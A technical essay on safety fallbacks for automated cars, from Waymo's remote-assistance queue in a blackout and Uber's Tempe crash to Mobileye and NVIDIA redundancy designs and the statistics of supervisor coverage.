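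*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A public transport vehicle lost 41 minutes. Waymo's hotline was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold, with one call lasting 53 minutes.

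The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service. Ending rides doesn't clear the streets immediately, because a car returning to its depot may have to cross more dark junctions.

The surge in requests doesn't explain every case. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic, more than two and a half hours before the surge.

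### How a whole fleet overloads a check

Suppose 800 cars share 20 remote assistants, who take 30 seconds to answer each request. These figures are illustrative, but the ratio of 40 cars per assistant is close to Waymo's in February 2026, when it had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars.

The assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car requests help once an hour, so the fleet sends about 13 requests a minute and cars rarely have to queue. An engineer who tested one car at one dark junction would see it receive an answer after 30 seconds and drive on.

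In a blackout, each car might ask after every 15 minutes of driving. The 800 cars then make 53 requests a minute, and a queue forms. It stops growing only because waiting cars don't make new requests. Once 200 cars are standing still, the other 600 make 40 requests a minute, which the assistants can just handle. In general, with N cars, c answers a minute and T minutes of driving between requests, the number standing still in an overloaded system is

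N − cT

Small changes have large effects:

| Situation in the blackout | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20 assistants, 30 seconds per answer | 200 | 5 minutes |
| The same, but 45 seconds per answer | 400 | 15 minutes |
| 30 assistants, 30 seconds per answer | About 26 | Just over 30 seconds |
| 20 assistants, but cars ask only every 45 minutes | About 9 | 30 seconds |

If the assistants need an extra 15 seconds to understand a chaotic junction, the number of stationary cars doubles. The connection delay hardly matters, since Waymo puts it at about 150 milliseconds each way for assistants in the US.

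The problem is worse on real streets than in this model because a stalled car traps the traffic behind it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. Smith also suspects that companies are poor at sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. For example, assistants who answer the oldest request first may clear a car to go when it is still stuck behind another car waiting for an answer.

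### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when its fleet was small, and was now adapting them to the fleet's current size. By the end of January 2026, it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It could also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there would send fewer requests. At a city hearing in March, Waymo apologised and said it had created a system for prioritising problems and given its hotline staff more training. It declined to say when it would have more capacity.

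In the queue example, asking less often works even better than hiring ten more assistants, but it also removes a check. During the blackout, police directed traffic at some junctions, where a car that follows the four-way-stop rule could disobey an officer. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026 over how its cars handled manually controlled intersections and closed freeway lanes. Hogan doesn't connect the recall with the blackout update, but a second opinion could be valuable at such junctions.

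Remote assistants can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation into a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The office asked seven companies how often their cars need remote help, and all seven refused to say. Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

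Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) suspected at first that the blackout had cut the mobile connection between the cars and the assistants. Waymo later described a backlog instead. That account fits the view of Philip Koopman, an expert on automated-vehicle safety. According to Fortune (2025), he called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

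In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argue that large fleets should need extra permits, for which they would have to show they can cope with large-scale failures. Cummings also wants regulators to require backup remote operations. Tesla (2026) told the regulator that its ride service had completed every trip on the day of the outage, but its cars had human drivers, who could cross junctions with failed traffic lights without asking for help.

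Smith asks the more basic question of whether a car that pauses in a live traffic lane has reached a minimal risk condition. Smith argues that if the car pauses where a human driver would not, it may belong in a lower category of automation that depends on a human to take over.

According to an analysis by the California Legislature, a state law requires driverless-car companies, from July 2026, to maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency services and to put a two-way voice link in each car. A phone line alone would not have solved the problem in December, when dispatchers already had one and spent most of their calls on hold.

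The California Public Utilities Commission's staff asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and Waymo described its incident teams and other measures. In August 2026 the staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of the state over an objection from San Diego's transit agency, which had cited the blackout. The commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) states that the objection was outside the scope of the review and that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for road safety.

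San Francisco had asked the Commission to deal with disaster planning early in its wider review of the rules. The first proposed decision from that review, the *Track 1A Decision* (2026), instead covers administrative matters such as exemptions, permits and airports. By early December 2026, no regulator appeared to have published its own finding on what caused the stalls.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

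Uber's car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with experimental driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel. On the night of 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 72 km/h when a pedestrian pushed a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that increased faster than 5 metres per second squared each second. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over in that time.

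Uber added the delay because it reasonably feared that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. If the danger remained after the delay and the software could still prevent the collision, it braked as hard as its limits allowed. If it could no longer prevent the collision, it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gently.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
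| 6 | 71 km/h | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 71 km/h | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies the object as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 km/h | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the software treats as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 km/h | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 72 km/h | The software classifies the object as a bicycle |
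| 2.5 | 72 km/h | It predicts that the bicycle will continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 70 km/h | It finds an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 70 km/h | It finds a bicycle fully in the car's path, and the one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 69 km/h | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 65 km/h | The delay ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
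| 0.02 | 63 km/h | The operator takes the wheel |

The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

The one-second delay was a serious flaw, but removing it would not have stopped the car in time. Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would still have reached that point at about 56 km/h, because the braking force had to build up slowly. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the speed would have been about 37 km/h.

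A decision to brake 2.5 seconds before impact would have stopped the car with about 6 metres to spare, even within the original limits. By then the sensors had been detecting the pedestrian for three seconds. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

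### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own emergency braking, which could have acted as a simple supervisor, but the car deactivated it whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere, and because the brake module couldn't prioritize one system over the other if both sent commands.

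Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, the car would have slowed enough for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three, it would have hit the pedestrian at less than 16 km/h. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the same model of car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

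With Volvo's system off, the operator was the only backup. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and prevent the crash. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any driver to respond.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one. It recorded its operators on camera but rarely reviewed the footage.

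After the crash, Uber removed the delay and allowed hard braking even when it could only reduce the severity of a collision. It also changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on priority rules so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop, so this is weak evidence of how the software would behave on a faster road.

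### Safety arguments for stopping, waiting and braking

Engineers can't treat any of these fallbacks as safe by default. Hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving, although the NTSB doesn't attribute this to needless braking. To justify a one-second delay, Uber would have needed evidence that the delay prevented more harm from needless braking than it caused by postponing necessary braking. Moderate braking during the check would have been a compromise. At 3 metres per second squared, a car loses about 11 km/h in one second, and the driver behind has more time to react than under hard braking.

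A car waiting for a remote assistant needs a time limit. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars seek a minimal risk condition, typically at the roadside, if they can't communicate with an assistant in time. A backlog of requests may not trigger this response, because the car is still connected while it waits for an answer. To cover this case, the car could start looking for a place to pull over if nobody has answered within, say, 30 seconds. Even a car that waits safely will eventually drain its battery. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that Waymos idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours.

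A shared fallback also needs a capacity limit, based on the worst event that could affect many cars at once rather than on an average day. In the queue example, the 20 assistants can support at most 600 cars in a blackout. The company could keep no more than 600 cars in any area that might lose power at once, employ more assistants or reduce the number of requests. It could also suspend the service as the queue builds up, but it would have to act fast, because about 125 of the 200 cars would already be standing still after 15 minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests.

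Tests with one car can't reveal this limit. San Francisco wants regulators to require emergency plans that match the size of each fleet. It also wants companies to test those plans with city agencies in tabletop exercises and, where requested, on the road.

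## Mobileye and NVIDIA, where one driving system checks another

A fallback that can only stop or wait will sometimes leave a working car in the way of an ambulance. Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated-driving technology to carmakers, and the chip company NVIDIA instead give the car a second system that can drive. If the car rejects the first system's plan, it can often continue with another.

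### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye published its design in *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* (November 2024). Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua explain in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (2024) that an automated car should go at least as long between failures as human drivers do and should not take unreasonable risks. They add the second requirement because drunk and careless drivers make the human average too easy to beat.

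The design has three subsystems. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a set of company slides, explain them with the task of locating the car's lane:

- The primary predicts where the lane is.
- The guardian checks whether that prediction is valid.
- The fallback makes its own prediction.

The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's answer if not. The same rule works for a driving plan. Simplex has a similar switch, but its second controller is deliberately simple, while Mobileye's fallback has to do the same job as the primary.

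### Why the car can't just take a vote

Voting works for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car following another must brake hard. If two of the car's three sensors indicate that it must, it brakes.

Majority voting can fail for driving plans because several different plans can be safe at once. Suppose a pallet is lying in the middle of a wide, empty road. One system plans to pass it on the left and another on the right, both at a steady speed. A third plans to go straight ahead and stop in front of it. All three plans are safe, but no two match, so there is no majority.

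Voting on each part of the plan separately is worse. Two of the three plans keep a steady speed, and the middle of the three directions is straight ahead, so a car that combined those results would drive into the pallet.

The guardian avoids this problem because it only has to check whether one plan is safe. It doesn't need to rank that plan above others or produce its own.

### Where 3ε² comes from

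Suppose each subsystem gives a wrong answer with probability ε, and the errors are independent. The whole system can then fail in three ways:

- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its plan, with probability ε².
- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its plan and the fallback is wrong too, with probability ε²(1 − ε).
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its plan and the fallback is wrong, with probability ε²(1 − ε).

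These add up to 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. A majority vote among three systems gives the same result. If each subsystem fails in one hour out of 1,000, the whole system fails in about 3 hours out of a million. This estimate treats two failures in the same hour as simultaneous, which is cautious if the failures last only seconds.

This works only if the guardian catches nearly all of the primary's bad plans. An ε of one in 1,000 means that it catches 99.9% of them. If it caught only 95%, it would accept 50 bad plans in a million hours, and the total would rise from 3 failures to about 52.

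Mobileye also argues for training the subsystems separately instead of feeding every sensor into one network. In a simplified mathematical model, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz give the network two easily learned signals, standing for radar and lidar, and a harder one, standing for the camera. The network quickly learns the easy signals but then makes very slow progress on the hard one, so its error rate stays near ε. Training separate systems and taking a vote among them reduces the error rate to the order of ε². The argument is plausible, but the model assumes that the sensors' errors are independent.

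### One shared cause can outweigh everything else

Suppose an event such as dense fog defeats the whole system with probability c, however good the subsystems otherwise are. The total probability of failure is then about

c + 3ε²

With ε at one in 1,000, even a rare shared cause soon dominates:

| Hours with a shared failure, per million | Total hours with a failure, per million | Part due to the shared cause |
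|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 10 | 13 | 77% |
| 100 | 103 | 97% |

Improving the subsystems barely helps after that. In the row with 10 shared failures, making all three subsystems ten times more reliable only reduces the total from 13 to about 10.

The subsystems' failures can coincide even if no subsystem causes another to fail and they share no parts. Suppose 1% of driving hours are foggy, and each subsystem fails in one foggy hour out of ten but never in clear weather. Its average failure rate is still one hour in 1,000. Even if the three fail independently of one another within the fog, the whole system fails in 280 hours out of a million, almost a hundred times the figure from the simple formula.

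Two driving systems should be less likely to fail together if they use different kinds of sensor. Mobileye has one channel that drives with cameras alone and another that drives with radar and lidar alone. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are unlikely to crash at the same moment.

But Mobileye filters both channels through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, its formal rules for distances and speeds, so an error in those rules could affect both. The company's slides also describe automatic labelling of training data. If both channels learn from the same labels, they could learn the same mistakes.

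### Mobileye's claim that it needs far less data

Mobileye's *True Redundancy* page claims that validating each software update would take hundreds of millions of hours of data for a system that merges its sensors early, but only tens of thousands of hours per channel for one that keeps them separate.

The arithmetic behind such a claim is easy to reconstruct. *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, a Mobileye article republished by the Edge AI and Vision Alliance, sets a target of 50 million hours between failures. By the 3/λ rule for road testing, showing this directly takes about 150 million hours without a failure. If the car instead has three independent subsystems, each with probability ε of failing in a given hour, setting 3ε² to one in 50 million allows each to fail about once in 12,000 hours. Showing that takes only about 37,000 hours for each subsystem.

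At BMW, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use the same reasoning in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the methods behind a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. In their simplified example, three sensors each encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss zero, one and two of them respectively. To allow for the small sample, they estimate the miss rates as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. A two-out-of-three vote would then miss about 11 pedestrians in a million. Testing the combined system directly would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many as each sensor needed.

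Both savings depend on failures being independent, which the tests can't establish. If Mobileye's three subsystems ran together for 37,000 hours and no two failed at once, that would show with 95% confidence only that joint failures happen less than once in about 12,000 hours, and the target is roughly 4,000 times stricter.

Werling and colleagues state that independence is an assumption for a first analysis, and their framework includes a later step for analysing dependent performance. Mobileye's validation figures are company claims, and the web page where they appear includes no measurement of how often the two channels fail together.

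### What could support independence

The most direct evidence would come from replaying each of the primary's failures through the other subsystems. If the failures are independent, the guardian and fallback should do no worse in those scenes than in others. Engineers would need to test this separately for fog, low sun, heavy spray and other difficult conditions, because an average over all conditions hides coinciding failures like those in the fog example.

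The guardian is hard to test because a good primary rarely fails. To show that the guardian accepts fewer than one bad plan in 12,000, engineers would need to test it on about 37,000 bad plans without a mistake. A primary that makes one bad plan every 12,000 hours would take more than 400 million hours to produce that many. Engineers can create bad plans artificially, but these may be easier to recognise than the ones the primary would make.

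They would also have to trace everything the subsystems share, including power supplies, sensor mountings, maps, training labels and safety rules. They could then use road data to check whether these shared elements explain the joint failures that occur. This is much more work than testing each channel for tens of thousands of hours, but it may still be easier than driving 150 million hours without a failure.

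### NVIDIA's learned driver and its older software

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV software also has two driving systems. According to NVIDIA, an end-to-end AI model does most of the driving, and a "classical" safety stack runs beside it. The learned side runs Alpamayo, a model that reasons about a scene before it plans a path. The classical stack has separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. On its product page, NVIDIA calls this stack "safety-certified" but doesn't name the standard or the certifier.

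Ralf Herrtwich, who heads NVIDIA's automotive software work in Germany, explained how the design came about in an interview with DVN (2026). The learned model is creative, but sometimes too creative, and it can propose an unsafe path. NVIDIA already had a conventional driving system that, Herrtwich said, "always drives correctly, but sometimes not entirely comfortably". The company therefore uses the old system to check the new one's paths, including paths the old system would never have proposed.

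NVIDIA's representatives have described the choice between the two systems in different ways:

| Who | How the car chooses |
|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, chief executive | An evaluator returns to the simpler system when confidence is low |
| Sarah Tariq, vice president | The car picks the safest and most comfortable path, usually the AI's |
| Ralf Herrtwich, senior director | The classical system filters out unsafe paths from the learned model |

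Huang's account comes from TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026), and Tariq's from RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026). The three accounts may describe parts of the same process, but the methods they describe have different weaknesses. A confidence test can miss an error when the model is confident but wrong. A safety check can catch that error if the classical system detects the obstacle. If the car weighs safety against comfort, its safety depends heavily on how much extra risk it accepts for a smoother ride.

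### What the evaluator tests

NVIDIA has not published the evaluator's tests, thresholds, or error rate. The product page for the newer NVIDIA Alpamayo Stack mentions "independent safety safeguards" but gives no criteria for them.

Herrtwich said NVIDIA filters "perhaps 2 per cent" of the model's output and hopes to reduce this to 0.2% in a few iterations. If these are shares of all planned paths, and the car plans ten times a second, they come to 720 rejections an hour now and 72 if NVIDIA reaches its target. NVIDIA hasn't said whether it counts this way. The rate doesn't measure how many dangerous paths the filter misses. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because rejections become rarer when the model improves or when engineers loosen the filter.

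For comparison, *SafetyNet* (2021) describes a rule-based layer that checks a learned planner. The main reasons for rejecting a path are that it would leave the drivable surface, hit a stationary obstacle, meet the predicted path of another road user, leave too small a gap to other traffic, or require steering too abrupt for the vehicle to perform.

In simulation, this layer cut collisions by 95% and close calls by 40%, but it also made the car behave too passively 29.5% more often. These results show that a fairly ordinary set of rules can catch many of a learned planner's errors. They don't show how well NVIDIA's evaluator works, but NVIDIA could publish the same kind of figures without revealing its code.

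In Herrtwich's account, the classical system acts as both guardian and fallback, which raises the question of what checks it. Suppose each of NVIDIA's two systems fails independently in one hour out of 1,000. They would then fail together in one hour out of a million. But the classical system could also fail alone, rejecting a good path and replacing it with a dangerous one of its own. If this happened in a tenth of its failures, it would add 100 dangerous hours per million. A separate guardian would prevent most of these, but NVIDIA hasn't made clear whether Huang's evaluator is one.

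The two systems may also share hardware. RoboHorizon reports that the Mercedes-Benz CLA has no lidar and runs both systems on a single NVIDIA Orin chip. If so, a chip failure could stop both, leaving the human driver as the backup.

### What Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA have put on the road

The CLA's system is Level 2, so a human has to supervise it at all times. The sources are unclear about when it launches in the United States. According to TechInformed, NVIDIA expected in January 2026 that the car would launch there in the first quarter. In its own announcement, NVIDIA expected the driver-assistance system to reach US roads by the end of the year, and its *Mercedes-Benz* page also gives "later this year".

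In October, Mercedes-Benz's technology chief Jörg Burzer said the companies had built the brand's first assistance system for urban point-to-point driving "for the western world" (Zurvas, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*). None of these statements confirms that American customers can use it.

Level 4 cars, which need no human driver within their ODD, are further away. In the NVIDIA article *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, Soares describes a planned robotaxi version of the S-Class with both driving systems, backup computers, and cameras, radar and lidar. This design would remove the single-chip weakness. Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* that Level 4 was still a development objective when the companies extended their partnership in October 2026. A week later, Potter reported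 in *Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push* that none of NVIDIA's European robotaxi, van and truck projects was yet running as a full commercial service on public roads.

So the version closest to customers still has an attentive human supervising both systems. Even a good record would not show how the evaluator performs when nobody is there to correct it.

### A simple supervisor or a full second system

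The main advantage of a second driving system is that the car can keep moving. *The Safety Shell* (2023) tested several designs on errors such as a missed object or a dangerous plan. Every design with some kind of check recognised the danger, but they differed in what they could do next:

- A basic monitor with a fallback could not continue the trip.
- A design that combined the channels' estimates of free space could continue after a missed object, but had to stop when the primary planned badly.
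- A design that checked Responsibility-Sensitive Safety's rules, but had no second planner, could not find a way around a pedestrian walking in its lane.

The Safety Shell chooses among several complete driving channels, so it can switch to one that has found a way past the problem. Adding a slower, safer third channel did not reduce its speed in these tests.

Keeping the car moving also reduces demand on remote assistants. Suppose 800 cars each have a problem once every 50 driving hours. If the only response is to stop, 16 cars stop every hour. A second system could let most of them reach the roadside or finish their trips.

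But the car loses some of this protection when a subsystem fails permanently. If Mobileye's primary breaks and the fallback has to drive alone, the risk rises from about 3ε² to ε. If ε is one in 1,000, an hour in that state is as risky as about 333 hours with everything working. The car should therefore use the remaining system to reach somewhere safe, unless engineers can show that it is reliable enough to drive alone.

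A full second system is also much harder to verify. It has to recognise road users, predict their movements and plan around them, so engineers face most of the problems that made them want a supervisor. NVIDIA's classical planner may be easier to analyse than a learned one, but it still depends on perception. The lidar detector in Perception Simplex does far less, which is why Bansal and colleagues could prove what it detects.

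Something also has to choose between the two systems. TTTech Auto's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a design by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz that gives this job to a separate decision subsystem, alongside the primary, monitor and fallback. If the decision subsystem fails, it can send the wrong plan to the wheels even when the others are working. Its failure rate adds to the total in the same way as c, so it needs to be small and simple enough to verify thoroughly.

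A simple supervisor is probably the better choice for a driver-assistance system, or for a slow vehicle that can stop almost anywhere. The case for a second system is stronger for a robotaxi on a motorway, where stopping in a lane is dangerous. The robotaxi could use both, with the second system handling most takeovers and a provable detector braking if neither system has detected a solid obstacle. Suppose 10 hours in a million contain a shared failure, half of these failures are missed obstacles, and the detector catches nine out of ten of those obstacles in time. Dangerous hours from shared failures would then fall from 10 to 5.5 per million. The detector would need its own lidar for this to work.

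## The argument that supervision can shorten assurance before each release

A provable obstacle detector might reduce a developer's work as well as prevent crashes. If it works equally well with any version of the driving software, the developer may need less evidence about each new version. The reduction could be large, because robotaxi companies update their software often and miles driven with an old version are weak evidence about the next one.

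This claim appears in *The Road to Safe Automated Driving Systems*, a 2025 review of methods for producing safety evidence, and in a companion document. The review's three authors include Martin Törngren, who also worked on the KTH supervisor. In the companion document, Gyllenhammar and colleagues write that suitable supervision "might ease the requirements on the assurance efforts done before deployment" and so bring each version to market sooner. This is one cautious sentence in a comparison of 17 methods, and they do not quantify the saving.

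The argument needs three premises:

- The supervisor prevents most of the harm that the nominal channel would otherwise cause.
- The supervisor rarely changes, so engineers can verify it thoroughly once.
- The supervisor works equally well whichever version of the nominal channel it is watching.

If all three are true, the evidence about the supervisor still applies to the next release, and the new nominal channel has to meet only a weaker standard.

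### How often the supervisor has to change

Gyllenhammar and colleagues themselves give reasons to doubt that the supervisor will rarely change. An OOD detector is trained on the same data as the component it guards, so engineers have to update it whenever they change that data. They also doubt that engineers could fully automate revising the minimal risk conditions and restricted domains when the ODD or the car's architecture changes, and they warn that this work might hinder frequent releases.

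In *Collection of research gaps*, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren also list scalability as an open obstacle for supervisors. An ADS has many interwoven functions, and it is unclear whether engineers can build and verify a supervisor for all of them.

How much evidence survives an update depends on the type of supervisor and on what has changed:

| Change in the release | What engineers need to check again |
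|---|---|
| Retrained obstacle detector | The OOD detector, and the share of the new detector's errors that the supervisor catches |
| New planner | False alarms, and how long the supervisor should wait for the planner to react |
| New camera or image processing | Every check that uses those images |
| Motorways added to the ODD | Speed limits, minimal risk conditions and restricted domains |

The Clausthal situation monitor is an extreme case, because engineers have to rerun its tests for every release.

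### The saving and what it costs to prove

Suppose a developer wants fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, a rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour. By the 3/λ rule, showing this directly takes about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. If the nominal channel fails at a rate λ and the supervisor's coverage is c, the rate for the whole car is

λ(1 − c)

With 99% coverage, the car still meets its target if the nominal channel fails once in a million hours. Testing the nominal channel then takes about 3 million hours. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week at an average of 25 miles per hour would finish in 19 weeks, compared with 36 years without the supervisor.

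But the developer also has to show that coverage is at least 99%. A supervisor with slightly lower coverage would still have almost a 5% chance of catching 299 failures in a row, so the supervisor has to catch about 300 dangerous nominal failures without a miss. If it misses one, the developer needs about 470 failures.

A nominal channel that fails once in a million hours takes 300 million hours to produce 300 failures. That is as long as testing the whole car directly, and the result is the same for any split between the two channels:

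| Nominal failures per hour | Coverage needed | Hours to test the nominal channel | Failures to test the supervisor | Hours of driving to collect those failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 99.99% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 300 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99.9% | 300,000 | 3,000 | 300 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 99% | 3 million | 300 | 300 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 90% | 30 million | 30 | 300 million |

Testing the supervisor takes about 3/(1 − c) failures, which occur at a rate of λ per hour. The test therefore takes about 3/(λ(1 − c)) hours, which is 3 divided by the target failure rate for the whole car. Splitting the claim in two saves no testing time if all the evidence comes from ordinary driving.

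The developer saves time only by finding failures faster than ordinary driving produces them. Engineers can simulate hazards, stage them on a test track, inject faults into the software or reuse failures from older versions of the nominal channel. As with Mobileye's guardian, these failures give the right coverage only if they resemble the ones the new version will have on the road.

The calculation also leaves out harm that the supervisor causes. Suppose it brakes needlessly once in 10,000 hours, and one in a thousand of these false alarms leads to a serious crash. That adds 10⁻⁷ crashes an hour, ten times the target for the whole car. A new nominal channel can raise this rate too, for instance by leaving smaller gaps to other traffic, which sets off the supervisor more often.

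### A better driver can make the supervisor worse

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this two-part calculation a tempting but "illusory" solution because coverage depends on the nominal channel. As training removes the failures that the supervisor handles well, a larger share of the remaining failures may be ones it handles badly.

For example, suppose a supervisor catches every failure to brake for a stationary obstacle but only half of the failures to react when another car cuts in. Three versions of a nominal channel might then compare like this:

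| Per million hours | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures with stationary obstacles | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Failures with cut-ins | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Coverage | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| Failures that the supervisor misses | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Version B fails a fifth as often as version A, but the car is no safer because the supervisor was already catching all the failures that B avoids. Version C also fails much less often than A, yet the car is 40% more dangerous than with A. An engineer who assumed that the supervisor still caught 95% of failures would expect it to miss about one of C's failures, when it actually misses seven.

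Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to drive, and saved copies at five stages of training. The monitor was a conventional program that used lidar to track obstacles and applied the emergency brake if the car came too close to one.

Each copy drove 2,400 scenarios without the monitor, continuing each one until it crashed or reached its destination. The scenarios combined 150 starting points with four levels of traffic and different random seeds. The researchers then replayed the same drives with the monitor on, letting it brake only in the last two seconds before each recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation from arising.

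These are the results in the lightest traffic:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

Between stages 2 and 5, the network's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the supervised car became slightly less safe. The effect was clearer with twice as many vehicles on the road, where the stage 5 network crashed 26% less often than the stage 2 network when driving alone but 18% more often with the monitor. An assessor who kept the coverage from stage 2 would have underestimated the crash rate at stage 5 by an average of 39% over all four traffic levels.

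The size of these effects means little for real cars, because even the best copy crashed every few kilometres and all five came from a single training run. Coverage also rose between some stages, such as 3 and 4. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, and say they don't know whether it is common. But coverage was much lower at stage 5 than at stage 2 at every traffic level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer who wants to reuse an old coverage figure therefore needs a reason to think the new version fails in similar ways.

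Terrosi and colleagues conclude that engineers have to assess the two channels together after every change to the learned channel. Engineers could reduce this work by measuring the supervisor's coverage separately for each type of failure. In the cut-in example, coverage of each type never changes, so engineers would only have to estimate how often the new version of the learned channel produces each type. This fails if a type is too broad, because a better version may handle all the gentle cut-ins and leave only the abrupt ones, which the supervisor is least likely to catch.

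### A supervisor that may be perfect

Coverage can't fall if the supervisor never misses anything. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out how much reliability a developer can claim for a system with a simple channel that might be perfect in this sense.

Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of software, and the assessors required it to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so an assessor might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

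Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a given demand, meaning an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Then

P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The system can't fail if the simple channel is perfect. If it is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which it fails every time the complex channel does. Whether the simple channel has a flaw is fixed by its design and doesn't depend on which demand comes next. Someone who knows the probability that the simple channel is imperfect and the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand can therefore multiply them to get an upper bound on the probability that the system fails.

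Multiplying two ordinary failure rates in this way would be wrong, because a difficult situation tends to make both channels fail. The 3ε² calculation for Mobileye's three subsystems had this problem in fog.

For a supervisor that monitors a working system, such as a car, the bound becomes

failure rate ≤ M + f_A × p_B

where f_A is the nominal channel's failure rate and M is the rate of failures from anything the two channels share. With f_A at one in a million hours and p_B at 1%, the second term is 10⁻⁸, the same as with 99% coverage. But the developer no longer needs 300 nominal failures, because the evidence for p_B comes from proofs, analysis and tests of the supervisor. It also remains valid when the nominal channel changes. This is the best foundation anyone has found for the argument that a supervisor can shorten the assurance of a new release.

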